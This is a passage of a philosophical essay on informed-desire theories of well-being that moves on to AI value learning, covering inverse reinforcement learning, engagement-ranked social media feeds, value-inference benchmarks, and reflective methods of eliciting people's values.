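Connie Rosati doubted that a person with one personality could fully appreciate two different lives. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her work, someone who chooses licorice ice cream over peach keeps the tastes she had before. But if she has to choose between becoming more sympathetic to other people and living in "resolute obtuseness", she is choosing which sensibilities to develop, and fully appreciating either life requires already being a certain sort of person. Anyone who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no character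 of her own, and so no basis for preferring one.

*Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's argument and collects several replies. Anton Tupa denies that the informed self has to live the lives it judges, since facts about a life could be enough to assess it. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as we do when ranking ice creams. A reader of the essay proposes that if informed versions of a person would recommend different lives, those lives are incomparable for her. The theory then can't rank those lives against each other, but it can still rank most lives.

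Norlin's own reply is to require less information. The adviser could know everything the person herself is capable of knowing, rather than everything about her options. This seems to answer the objection in Helen's case, because she has to compare two lives, not all possible ones, and by fifty she has lived one and begun the other.

If a person's good is only what she would want given what she is capable of knowing, then people with limited capacities cannot be wrong about goods they are unable to understand. If a man is incapable of understanding what friendship is like, nothing he can know will make him want it, and the theory implies that he misses nothing by living alone. Some defenders might accept this, because friendship would presumably do little for such a man. But it is an odd result for anyone who wanted the theory to explain how a person can fail to see her own good.

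### Taking advice from a stranger

Rosati also questioned why a person should care what her informed self wants. A person without empathy may freely tell her friends what is wrong with them. Her informed self needs empathy to understand how that feels to them, and wishes she were kinder, but she may be unmoved by that wish. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary version of herself who loves chocolate would like her to order the chocolate pie. Rosati's objection assumes that nothing can be good for a person unless she is capable of caring about it.

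Sarch (2010) examines five arguments that Rosati gives for this premise and finds that none of them works. Even someone who accepts the premise can resist her conclusion, since people often care about what they would want if they knew more. Sobel points out that visitors to a strange town ask the locals where to eat, and that it would be odd for a visitor to refuse to ask because the wishes she would form after hearing the answer seemed alien to her. But a restaurant tip helps the visitor get the kind of meal she already likes, whereas Rosati's adviser may care about different things altogether and may no longer be someone whose advice the person has reason to take.

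Shemmer raises the further problem that an informed self might want all sorts of things for the actual self. The informed self might want leisure for himself and hard work for the actual self, which would show only that he is perverse. One could require him to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for the other person, which is what the theory was supposed to define. Railton's wording suggests a better answer. Lonnie-Plus has to say what he would want if he were in Lonnie's place, so he is planning for a position he imagines being in himself and needs only ordinary prudence.

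This definition works well for an upset stomach, but less well when the informed self is very different from the actual one. Sobel suggested that an informed self might find our lives so limited that it would rather we were dead. Many people say they would rather be dead than have dementia, but Rupina enjoyed most of her days with it, which shows that such a reaction can be a poor guide to a person's good.

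Shemmer proposes that the adviser, a person's better-informed self, should want for her only what she could reasonably come to accept. Suppose the adviser undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require. The adviser would now like the actual person to be devout, but it would be unreasonable for her to take up a faith on those grounds. So the adviser's wishes can count only if the adviser could, at least in principle, justify them to her or to someone she has good reason to trust. Shemmer concludes that the adviser can reasonably want for her only what the adviser could reliably convey to her, and that a person's good, as we ordinarily understand it, has no such limit. This seems right, since an antibiotic would be good for a village healer's patient who needs it even if nobody he trusts could explain it to him.

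### How the facts are presented

In *Brandt's Definition of Good* (1988), David Velleman objected that there is no single way to present the facts to someone. We can put the same facts into words, pictures or figures, and what a person wants after considering them depends partly on which we choose. Brandt asked for an ideally vivid presentation, but that doesn't determine which vivid presentation to use. Suppose we want Helen at thirty to understand what she will miss if she spends twenty-five years at her firm. We could show her a film of one lonely Sunday, or tell her that she will see her closest friend about forty times. She might cry at the film and shrug at the number. Both presentations are accurate, and neither seems to be the one that reveals what she really wants.

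Showing her everything in every possible form would not obviously help, because the order and emphasis would still affect her. Vivid information can also distort judgment. A detailed film of a routine operation could put a sensible patient off having it, even though he would be much better off afterwards.

The best reply is that the purpose of informing someone limits which presentations are fair. If the purpose is to convey what an option would be like for the person who lives it, a film of surgeons at work is a poor way to inform a patient who will be asleep during the operation. The lonely Sunday is a fair sample only if most of Helen's Sundays would be like that. This rules out many presentations but probably leaves more than one. If Helen would choose the firm after some fair presentations and choose her friends after others, the theory should say that neither life is better for her.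 That result is tolerable when the choice is close. It would be more damaging to the theory if what people wanted often depended on the presentation. Whether it does is a question for psychology, and Velleman's argument can't settle it alone.

### Why improve wants that create value?

Sobel set out to answer a challenge from David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005). If Helen's watch might be slow, she has a reason to change the battery, because the time doesn't depend on what her watch shows. But if whatever the watch showed were the right time, a new battery would be pointless. Enoch thinks informed-desire theorists face the same problem. If our wants were a means of detecting what is good, we would have an obvious reason to improve them. But these theorists hold that wants make things good, so Enoch asks why Helen's actual wants shouldn't do that just as well as the wants she would have if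 better informed.

*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of Piper's book, raises much the same question about Brandt's test, namely whether a desire becomes rational by surviving the test or survives because the person sees that it was already rational. Brandt had to give the first answer, since the second assumes that some desires are rational by a standard other than the test.

One could defend replacing actual wants with informed ones by the results, since informed wants better fit our beliefs about what is good for people. Enoch replies that many theories could fit those beliefs, and that a good theory needs some other reason in its favour. Lewis appealed to the ordinary practice of trying to imagine something more fully when we doubt whether it would be good for us. Enoch answers that people do this because they assume there is an independent fact to discover. He grants that a theorist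 could call this assumption confused and offer a reformed idea of value that does without it. According to Sobel, most defenders of informed desires, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis, were offering such a reformed idea, so Enoch's concession is a large one.

Sobel's own answer starts from a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might vary the order of the flavours, have her rinse her mouth between them, and make sure she is equally hungry each time. These precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour. They make sense even though only her own liking settles which flavour is her favourite, and the tester can choose them without any view about which flavour should win. In the same way, Sobel argues, the facts that an informed self needs to get right are about what each option would be like, not about value.

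Sobel argues that accurate impressions should matter even to someone who thinks that wants create value, because a desire based on a false picture is not, in an important sense, a desire for the thing itself. If Helen wanted partnership because she pictured respect and good company, and partnership consists of billing targets and committee meetings, then she never wanted partnership as it really is. This seems right, and it is close to how people talk when they say that they didn't really want something after all. Enoch wasn't persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

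The answer gives much more reason to correct Helen's forecast, as Sidgwick did, or her imagination, as Lewis did, than to repeat the same facts to her until a desire fades. It also depends on a perfect forecast, which Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could have. In 2009 he accepted that a theory loses this rationale to the extent that it can't guarantee such a forecast. A defender who limits the information to avoid the earlier objection therefore weakens the reply to Enoch. Perhaps the defender can accept this, since Helen's picture of what she wants can be more or less accurate. Her wants would then have more authority the better she understood what she wanted, though none would have complete authority.

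Another response to Enoch is to go back to actual wants. Donald Hubin counts only what people actually want for its own sake. Lonnie wants to feel better, and milk is a bad way to do that, so we don't need Lonnie-Plus to explain his mistake. If Helen is disappointed by partnership, that suggests she never wanted it for itself. Heathwood also defends actual desires against the objection, which Griffin called "overwhelming", that some wants are ill-informed or otherwise defective. A defender can say that satisfying an ignorant want is good as far as it goes but bad overall because it frustrates so many other wants. These views explain many everyday mistakes. They have more trouble with a Helen who wants status for its own sake, gets it and likes it, but would have wanted it much less if she had known the alternatives.

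### Griffin's requirement

Griffin thought that neither actual desires nor informed ones were enough on their own. In *Well-Being* (1986), he argued that an informed desire has to become an actual one before satisfying it benefits the person. He gave the example of caviar. Perhaps I would love it if I had trained my palate, but you do me no favour by serving it to me tonight, because without that training I might get nothing out of it.

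The requirement allows for pleasant surprises. Someone who has never wanted pineapple may taste it in a fruit salad and immediately want what she is eating. But the requirement rules out the benefits Helen's guardian hoped to give her at forty. A fully informed Helen would have wanted evenings with her friends, but the real Helen sat through the dinners wanting to be at the office. On Griffin's view, those evenings did not benefit her in themselves, though they may have helped her become someone who wanted such evenings. The later evenings, which she looked forward to, did benefit her.

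Griffin's view is close to Dworkin's endorsement constraint, but it requires a desire rather than a judgment. So Arneson's Stoic Samantha can benefit from her love affair on Griffin's view but not on Dworkin's, as long as being glad when the man comes home counts as wanting his company.

Requiring both an actual and an informed desire also helps with the gratitude that pressure can produce. Suppose a guardian wore Helen down until she lived for embroidery. She would actually desire it, but her desire would not be an informed one if she would lose interest once she saw clearly what else she could do with her evenings. The requirement helps less if the pressure has changed her so thoroughly that she would still prefer embroidery whatever she learned. She would then be like the grass counter, and the theory would imply that embroidery is her good.

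## What choices reveal about values and what they cannot settle

Griffin made a person's good depend on what she actually wants and what she would want if she understood her options, neither of which an outsider can observe. People who build AI assistants have to work from what they can observe and decide which of a person's attitudes an assistant should serve. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six candidates: her instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values.

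Suppose Helen tells an assistant to keep her evenings free. If it follows her instructions literally, it declines everything, including a call from the hospital where her mother is a patient. If it follows her intentions, it puts the call through but turns down parties, because it understands that she wants the time for work. An assistant guided by her revealed preferences, which are inferred from her choices, would book more client dinners, because she has accepted nearly every one for ten years. An assistant guided by her ideal preferences would book what she would want if she were rational and well informed, which might be an evening with an old friend. One that served her interests would book the same evening because friendship is good for her, whether or not she would ever want it. By values, Gabriel meant what the assistant morally ought to do, as an individual or a society judges it.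 An assistant guided by values might refuse to cancel on a trainee Helen had promised to help.

Engineers like revealed preferences because choices leave records. Gabriel objected that people choose things that harm them, want to control how others live, and come to want less when their circumstances are poor. He favoured principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair. But in making these objections, he took for granted that a system can work out what someone prefers from her choices, and even that is doubtful.

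### From choices to rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. Given records of an expert driver, for example, a system searches for a reward function under which this driving would earn high reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why engineers often prefer this to copying the driver. A reward function is usually much shorter than a full description of the driver's behaviour, it carries over better to unfamiliar roads, and a system that has it may learn to drive better than the expert.

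The earliest methods looked for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour beat all the alternatives. Since people make mistakes, most later work assumes only that they choose better options more often than worse ones. The usual formula, known as Boltzmann rationality, makes the chance of choosing an option *c* proportional to an exponential:

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × R(*c*))

Here R(*c*) is the reward the person expects from the option, and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. If β is 0, she chooses at random. As β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best. With only two options, A and B, the odds depend on the difference between their rewards:

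P(A) / P(B) = exp(β × (R(A) − R(B)))

Engineers use the same formula to learn from comparisons, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, raters look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A program scores every answer so that the formula reproduces the raters' choices as closely as possible. If 80 percent of raters prefer one answer and β is 1, its score has to be ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than the other's, because the odds are four to one. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

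### Phone or sleep

Maya, a hypothetical student, takes her phone to bed and, on 80 percent of nights, scrolls until one in the morning instead of sleeping. With β = 1, the formula implies that the phone's reward is 1.39 higher than that of sleep. A system that accepted this would conclude that she values the phone more and might queue more videos for her.

But suppose Maya values sleep more, by 1, and also feels a pull towards the phone of about 2.39 that is unrelated to her values. The net pull is 1.39 in the phone's favour, so she again picks it on 80 percent of nights. She could even tend to pick whatever she values less, which the formula represents with a negative β.

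| Explanation | Value of phone minus value of sleep | Pull towards phone | β | Nights on phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers the phone | 1.39 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| She prefers sleep but feels a pull | −1 | 2.39 | 1 | 80% |
| She tends to pick what she values less | −1.39 | 0 | −1 | 80% |

Watching Maya for another year would give a more exact figure than 80 percent, but it would not favour any row of the table. Changing her circumstances doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose she gets up to use the phone on 27 percent of nights when it is charging in the kitchen. This fits the second explanation, because the pull disappears when the phone is out of reach, and a preference for sleep of 1 yields 27 percent. It fits the first equally well if the walk to a cold kitchen makes using the phone worth 2.39 less to her. To choose between them, we have to assume something about whether distance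 weakens a temptation or only adds effort.

### Why simplicity does not help

Most people would favour the second explanation, especially if Maya complained every morning about being tired. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether anything in her behaviour could justify that preference. They modelled a person as a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases and lapses. Her policy π is what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour if *p*(R) = π. To set aside the practical difficulty of observing people, they imagined a system that already knows her whole policy and so can learn nothing more by watching her.

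Their first result is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that produces the policy regardless of the reward function. What Maya does at night is therefore compatible with her valuing the phone, valuing sleep or valuing nothing except counting blades of grass.

A system that picks the wrong reward function can do a lot of damage. Define the regret of a policy as the reward it loses compared with the best available policy. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which holds for any policy π the system might follow:

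max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever the system does, some reward function consistent with the evidence gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

Any set of observations is compatible with countless absurd hypotheses, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tried this, measuring the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out. It failed because some absurd explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. One is that Maya values nothing and just does what she does. Another is that she values exactly what she does at each moment and chooses it flawlessly. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and these two add only a line or two to that. An explanation that people would find reasonable has to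 add much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. They note that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating values from errors despite centuries of trying. Another of their results does not depend on this step. If we reverse both halves of the most reasonable explanation of Maya's behaviour, she values the opposite of what we thought and her planner works against whatever she values. The two reversals cancel out and her behaviour stays the same, as in the third row of the table. The reversed explanation is almost exactly as simple as the original, and which of them is slightly shorter may depend on the programming language. So even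 if the reasonable explanation were one of the simplest, simplicity would be a poor guide to whether Maya loves or hates the things she reliably chooses.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that the theorem is closely related to Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. More data and computing power would not remove this limit. Listening to Maya would not remove it either without further assumptions, because speech is also behaviour. A planner could make her say "I should sleep more" out of politeness. We have to assume that people who make such remarks usually mean them and have some idea of what they are talking about.

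People nevertheless learn what others value every day, and they often agree about who is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to value and what counts as approximately rational, and that they did not learn these from observation alone. An AI system would need such assumptions too.

### Assumptions that help

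The weakest candidate is already part of the formula. If β is positive and there is no separate pull, Maya's errors are random, and only the first row of the table remains. This works when mistakes are scattered, but when a person makes the same mistake night after night, the system treats it as a value.

Researchers can instead build known biases into the planner. Owain Evans and colleagues modelled people who plan only a short way ahead or give too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred a person's biases and preferences together. If Maya cares about tomorrow's exam at noon but hardly at all at midnight, such a system could attribute the difference to a bias. However, it would misread any bias its designers had not anticipated. Other researchers have let a system learn the planner. The system starts by assuming that people are close to rational, then adjusts the planner to fit their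 behaviour.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends assuming that people are resource-rational, meaning that they make sensible use of their limited time, attention and computing power. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning, so a habitual choice is weaker evidence of what someone cares about than a considered one. Suppose Maya spends an afternoon thinking about her sleep and then installs an app that locks her phone at eleven. An AI system should give that decision more weight than a tap on the screen at midnight, as a friend would. But the rule that considered choices count for more is a normative assumption that does not come from Maya's choices.

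Helen chose her firm over her friends after a good deal of thought. If she was wrong about what is worth caring about, a better model of her lapses would not reveal it, because she chose as she meant to.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies have Maya's problem on a much larger scale. They rank posts mainly by predicting which ones a user will click on, reply to or linger over, and so treat attention as a revealed preference. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the posts chosen this way with what users say they want to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, for each one, the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the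 two sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

Overall, readers rated the ranked posts very slightly higher than those in the newest-first list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the ranked political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked political posts were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and ranked posts made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when it ranks posts for them.

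So people spent more time on a ranking whose political posts they wanted less. The gap is modest, and it does not prove that the survey answers were the better guide. Someone may say she wants calm political discussion because saying so sounds good, which is one reason economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over surveys. But if anger reliably holds people's attention whether or not they value it, the standard formula wrongly counts that pull as a preference.

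Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked posts by what users said they wanted, using the roughly twenty posts each participant had rated. It contained less anger and less hostility between political groups, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing posts by the reader's opponents and attacks on her own side. Attacks on her opponents remained about as common. Stated preferences can therefore be mistaken too. If a voter would be better off hearing from people she disagrees with, we won't learn this from a survey that asks which posts she likes. But the simulation had few posts to rank, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so there may have been few civil posts by opponents to choose from.

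*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied the same site, now called X, with a more direct measure of values. In autumn 2024, 715 American users reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model labelled the values expressed in the posts on their feeds. Posts from the accounts they followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302, where 1 would be a perfect match. The values that X's ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with theirs (−0.150). The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

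Replies may explain part of this mismatch. The posts that people liked or shared tended to match their values, but the posts that Democrats replied to ran slightly against theirs (−0.070). People often reply in order to argue, and X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argues with a post may get more posts like it. This evidence is thin, because it comes from 961 likes, shares and replies by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the idea that replies cause the mismatch still needs testing. But following an account is usually a more considered choice than replying to a post that annoyed you, and the contrast between them is a reason to give considered choices more weight, in line with resource rationality.

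### Guessing the value behind a choice

Even a considered choice leaves open what the person valued about it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain her treatment options. They all happen to be family doctors. An assistant could infer that she wants explanations or that she wants family doctors. If it wrongly infers that she wants family doctors, it may steer her away from a specialist who would explain things just as well.

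Ashkinaze and colleagues tested which kind of inference language models tend to make. They showed nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta up to 40 choices an imaginary user had made between two AI products. The user always chose the product with the same moral or social value and the same superficial feature. For example, the chosen product might avoid harming people and use formal language, while the rejected one put fairness first and used informal language. The researchers then swapped the superficial features and asked which product the user would choose. A model that had inferred that the user cared about avoiding harm should pick the product that avoids harm, even though it now uses informal language.

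The models followed the value in only 30 percent of tests, with individual scores from 23 to 40 percent, where chance would have given 50. Showing them 40 choices instead of 5 made no difference, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The figure fell to 25 percent when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, and rose to just 33 percent when they explicitly told the models to go by the underlying value.

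One could object that the models did nothing wrong, because the user's choices were designed to fit both explanations equally well and so didn't make the value the right answer. This is Maya's problem again, with style in place of the pull. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to predict that a user will follow a value. To check that people find such predictions natural, they told participants which value a user held, and the participants predicted the matching choice in 91 percent of trials. But these participants didn't have to work out the value themselves, so we don't know how people would have done in the models' place.

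The objection is much weaker against the last result. Models told to go by the value still went by style about two times in three, even though the instruction removed the ambiguity. They seem to have had trouble recognizing which value the choices had in common. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier and are far behind today's best models, which may do better.

### Preferences in place of values

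To build systems that learn values instead of style, researchers need some idea of what a value is. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed how the research literature treats values. They started with four influential papers on AI value alignment, collected 576 papers that cited them, and worked down from the most cited until they had 94 that dealt centrally with values. Of these, 79 percent neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences in place of values, and 87 percent relied on utility maximization, which treats good behaviour as getting as much as possible of a single quantity.

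The last two figures partly reflect how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. All four starting papers concern human feedback or comparisons, so the papers that build on them were likely to use preferences. Whether a paper describes its idea of values is also a matter of judgment, and the readers who coded the papers agreed about it only 75 percent of the time. But even if the true figure were well below 79 percent, the omission would be striking in research on aligning AI with human values. One of the four starting papers was more explicit than most, stating that its method fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

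*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls this way of thinking preferentism and argues against treating preferences as basic. People construct preferences from reasons and values, and a preference records only which option the person favored. Suppose Helen goes to a client dinner instead of a friend's birthday party. She may have gone out of ambition or loyalty to the client, or because parties make her shy. These motives would lead her to different choices next month, when the client has left and the friend is ill. A system that stores only the preference has no good way to predict what she will do.

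The paper's second objection is that people cannot always rank their options. Its example is someone who must either stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither, yet not regard them as equally good. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would settle the matter, but it probably wouldn't. A reward function has to give each option a number, so it can represent her only as preferring one or being indifferent. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites experiments in which about half of the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow. These people need not be confused, as some may care about things that they cannot measure on one scale.

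Finally, people who rate a chatbot's answers are usually judging how well an answer follows the instructions or whether it is harmless, not saying what they want from life. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that their ratings are evidence about the standards for a good assistant, and that developers should aim at those standards instead of anyone's preferences. A good assistant would help the would-be emigrant understand her choice without pretending to know which country is better for her. It would also recognize that her values can matter more than what she asks for at the moment.

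This argument about what assistants should aim at is persuasive, but finding out what a particular person values is still difficult. A good assistant would respect Maya's values over her passing wants, but if she asks for one more video at midnight, it would still have to work out whether the video is a passing want or one of the pleasures she lives for. The paper accepts that assistants will have to learn each user's preferences as well as the general standards.

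### Preferences as evidence

A defender of preferences can agree that they are not values and still use them as evidence. The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson defended welfare economics this way. Economists often judge a policy by how far it gives people what they prefer. This looks like a mistake if people can prefer what is worse for them. Hausman and McPherson replied that economists don't have to claim that a person's welfare consists in getting what she prefers. They need only assume that people pursue their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. Preferences are then a reliable sign of what is good for people, whether the desire theorist or the list theorist is right about what that is.

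In *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Sarch (2015) objects that treating preferences as evidence of welfare does not fully solve the problem, because Hausman and McPherson have not shown that preferences are reliable enough or that they are the best evidence we have. Testing their reliability would require another measure of how people's lives are going, such as their health, their moods or what they say about their choices years later. If such a measure exists, one may ask why economists shouldn't use it directly.

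Preferences are probably good evidence about some things and poor evidence about others. Maya is an excellent judge of which breakfast she likes, because she eats breakfast every day and finds out at once if she has chosen badly. She is also a good judge of how much sleep she needs, but at midnight she doesn't act on that judgment. Helen at forty was pursuing her interests as she saw them, but she was choosing a way of life for the first and only time, and it took her decades to notice what was missing. A system that used choices as evidence could rely on Maya's choice of breakfast, discount her choice to stay up late and remain unsure about Helen's choice of career. To do so, it would need a view about when people judge well. This view would be one of the extra assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires, and at least people could argue about it openly.

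### Beliefs about one's own values

John Wentworth proposed, with the example of the diner and the ant larvae, that felt reward is evidence about one's own values. If so, a person has to infer her values from evidence, much as an observer does. In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward function represents what the person is pursuing. For Wentworth, reward is more like a thermometer reading, which is evidence of the temperature but can be wrong.

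Maya's pleasure in scrolling is some evidence that she values it. But she knows that the company designed its feed to hold her attention, and she would probably feel the same pleasure even if she saw no value in scrolling, so she should give the pleasure less weight. Other evidence isn't a feeling. When Wentworth's diner hears that the larvae are healthy to eat, he thinks better of them without enjoying them any more, because he already believes that health is valuable.

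If this is right, a system meant to learn Maya's values should treat her choices, her pleasures and her current opinion of what she values as evidence rather than simply copy them, because she may be wrong about her own values. The proposal allows for mistakes that revealed preferences leave out. It also explains why Maya might be glad if a system disagreed with her, provided it could point to something she had overlooked.

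One reader of the proposal objected that learning means getting closer to a fact, and that people's desires might just shift over the years without getting closer to anything. When another reader asked where the values themselves come from, Wentworth answered that people value many different things, and that some of their estimates may represent something real while others do not. For example, a belief about where the dog is in your flat represents something real only if you have a dog. He conceded that we do not yet understand what it takes for a belief about one's values to represent something real. Until someone explains that, we can't use the proposal to tell whether a person has learned about their values or their desires have just changed.

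Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem adds the difficulty that the same history of choices and pleasures fits many combinations of values and errors. Like anyone watching her, Maya has to assume that some of her feelings are better evidence than others. But she has more to go on than a log of her nights. She may remember picking up the phone because she was lonely, or because she dreaded the next morning, and she can tell someone who asks.

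## Learning values by asking people to reflect

Maya could tell an assistant that she would rather sleep than scroll. But if it asked her what she values in general, she might say "health" or "balance", and the assistant couldn't work out from either word what to do at midnight. Some researchers therefore build systems that first help people examine their values and then learn from what those people say. Behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish a person's values from her lapses, so the researchers also assume that people describe their values better once they have thought about them.

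### A conversation that becomes a reward function

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built such a system and tested it first on the idea of respect. They used a simple computer game in which a blue character moves around a grid of 36 squares, collecting apples and garbage. The grid consists of four orchards, and the character owns only one of them. The user has to teach the system what it would mean for the character to treat its neighbours respectfully.

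The system groups a large collection of recorded games by similarity and picks the most typical game from each group, so that a few examples cover very different behaviour. The user watches these games and explains in a few sentences whether the character behaved respectfully. A language model then generates a guess about what she is basing her judgments on and a question about other considerations. For example, the guess might be that she objects whenever the character leaves its own orchard, and the question might be whether she also cares if it steals apples or helps pick up garbage. She says whether the guess is right and whether the other considerations matter to her. If the exchange changes her mind, she can judge the first games again.

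Next, the system looks for games it is unsure about. The language model reads the whole conversation and estimates the probability *p* that a new game counts as respectful by her standards and the probability *q* that it does not. Its uncertainty is:

U = 1 − |*p* − *q*|

If *p* is 0.55 and *q* is 0.45, the uncertainty is 0.9, but if they are 0.99 and 0.01, it is only 0.02. The system asks her about the game with the highest uncertainty and adds her answer to the conversation. In principle, it repeats this until no game's uncertainty exceeds a set limit. In the experiments, it went through each stage only once, to save time.

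The transcript then serves as her reward function. To score a new game, the language model reads the transcript and the game, and returns 1 if *p* is greater than *q* and 0 otherwise. Because it reads the whole game, it can apply rules that depend on the order of events, such as "pick up the garbage before taking an apple".

Twenty-one people at the University of Waterloo taught the system what they meant by respect. Each then labelled the same 50 games, and the researchers tested the system's predictions on 20 of them. The system scored 68 percent on an accuracy measure where guessing scores 50 percent. A baseline that used participants' explanations without the reflective exchange scored 59 percent, as did small neural networks that were each trained on 30 of one participant's labels. A single network trained on everybody's labels scored 48 percent, probably because the participants meant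 very different things by respect. Blair and colleagues found twelve considerations in the participants' explanations, and only one pair of participants relied on the same set.

In the second test, nine participants decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve when it could not avoid an accident. The reflective system got 65 percent right and the baseline 53 percent, but networks trained on 30 of a participant's own labels reached 79 percent when they received each dilemma as a list of numbers. The conversation needed far fewer examples but took more than eighteen minutes, while labelling 30 dilemmas took about seven at the participants' average pace. Reflection therefore did better than labelling when people disagreed about what a word meant, and worse when most of them followed similar rules, such as minimizing deaths.

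The advantage over the baseline is harder to interpret. Blair, Larson and Law (2024) explain in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, an earlier version of the study, that the baseline used only what participants wrote before the reflective exchange. The full system therefore had more text from each person, some of it more recent. Suppose a participant starts out thinking that respect means staying in your own orchard, and one of the system's questions persuades her that clearing a neighbour's garbage is respectful too. She labels the test games after changing her mind, so the baseline loses points for predicting her old idea, even if that idea expressed her values better. Collecting labels before the conversation as well would show how much of the nine-point gain comes from people changing their minds.

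### Turning an opinion into a value

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used conversations on more divisive subjects and tried to combine many people's values into a single guide for an AI system, using a method they call moral graph elicitation. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, and asked them how ChatGPT should respond to one of three requests. In the first, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do. In the second, a parent wants a ten-year-old son who refuses to do his homework to behave properly. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used.

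The study follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining a value as a criterion for making choices that is not merely a means to something else. If you are choosing a restaurant for an evening with an old friend, you check that it is open and look for somewhere intimate enough to talk. Only intimacy is a value here, because it reflects what you care about in the friendship.

GPT-4, the language model that conducted the interviews, therefore asked people what they pay attention to when they choose. If someone answered with a slogan, it could ask what good the slogan was meant to protect. It could also ask for a story from the person's own life or about someone they admired. It then wrote a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to pay attention to. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97 percent of participants ended up with a card, and that the process usually took about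 fifteen minutes.

One participant first wrote that the girl should not have an abortion, because life is sacred and it would be murder. GPT-4 asked about a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her. She recalled once thinking she was pregnant at college, and said she would have had an abortion then because she was mainly concerned about herself. She said she now tries to think of how others would feel and looks to the Bible for guidance. GPT-4 used these answers to produce a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

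She accepted the card only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in what she considers a false religion would violate her own. GPT-4 asked if she would be satisfied with the card as it was, and she said no. It then asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered yes, "but only with fellow Christians". GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value but did not reword the card.

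The interview brought out experiences and concerns missing from her first answer. But she started with a claim about what is wrong for everyone and ended with a card about helping each user follow their own beliefs, an approach she had explicitly refused to endorse. Klingefjord and colleagues count the move away from slogans as progress, because people who disagree about slogans often recognize the values behind them. In her case, the slogan may have been closer to what she believed than the card was.

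### Which of two values is wiser

An AI system can't determine from the cards alone which value to follow when values conflict, so Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants to compare them. GPT-4 took two related cards, proposed an underlying concern that both shared, and wrote a short story in which someone moves from one value to the other. Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second and labelled it with the kind of situation it applies to. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.

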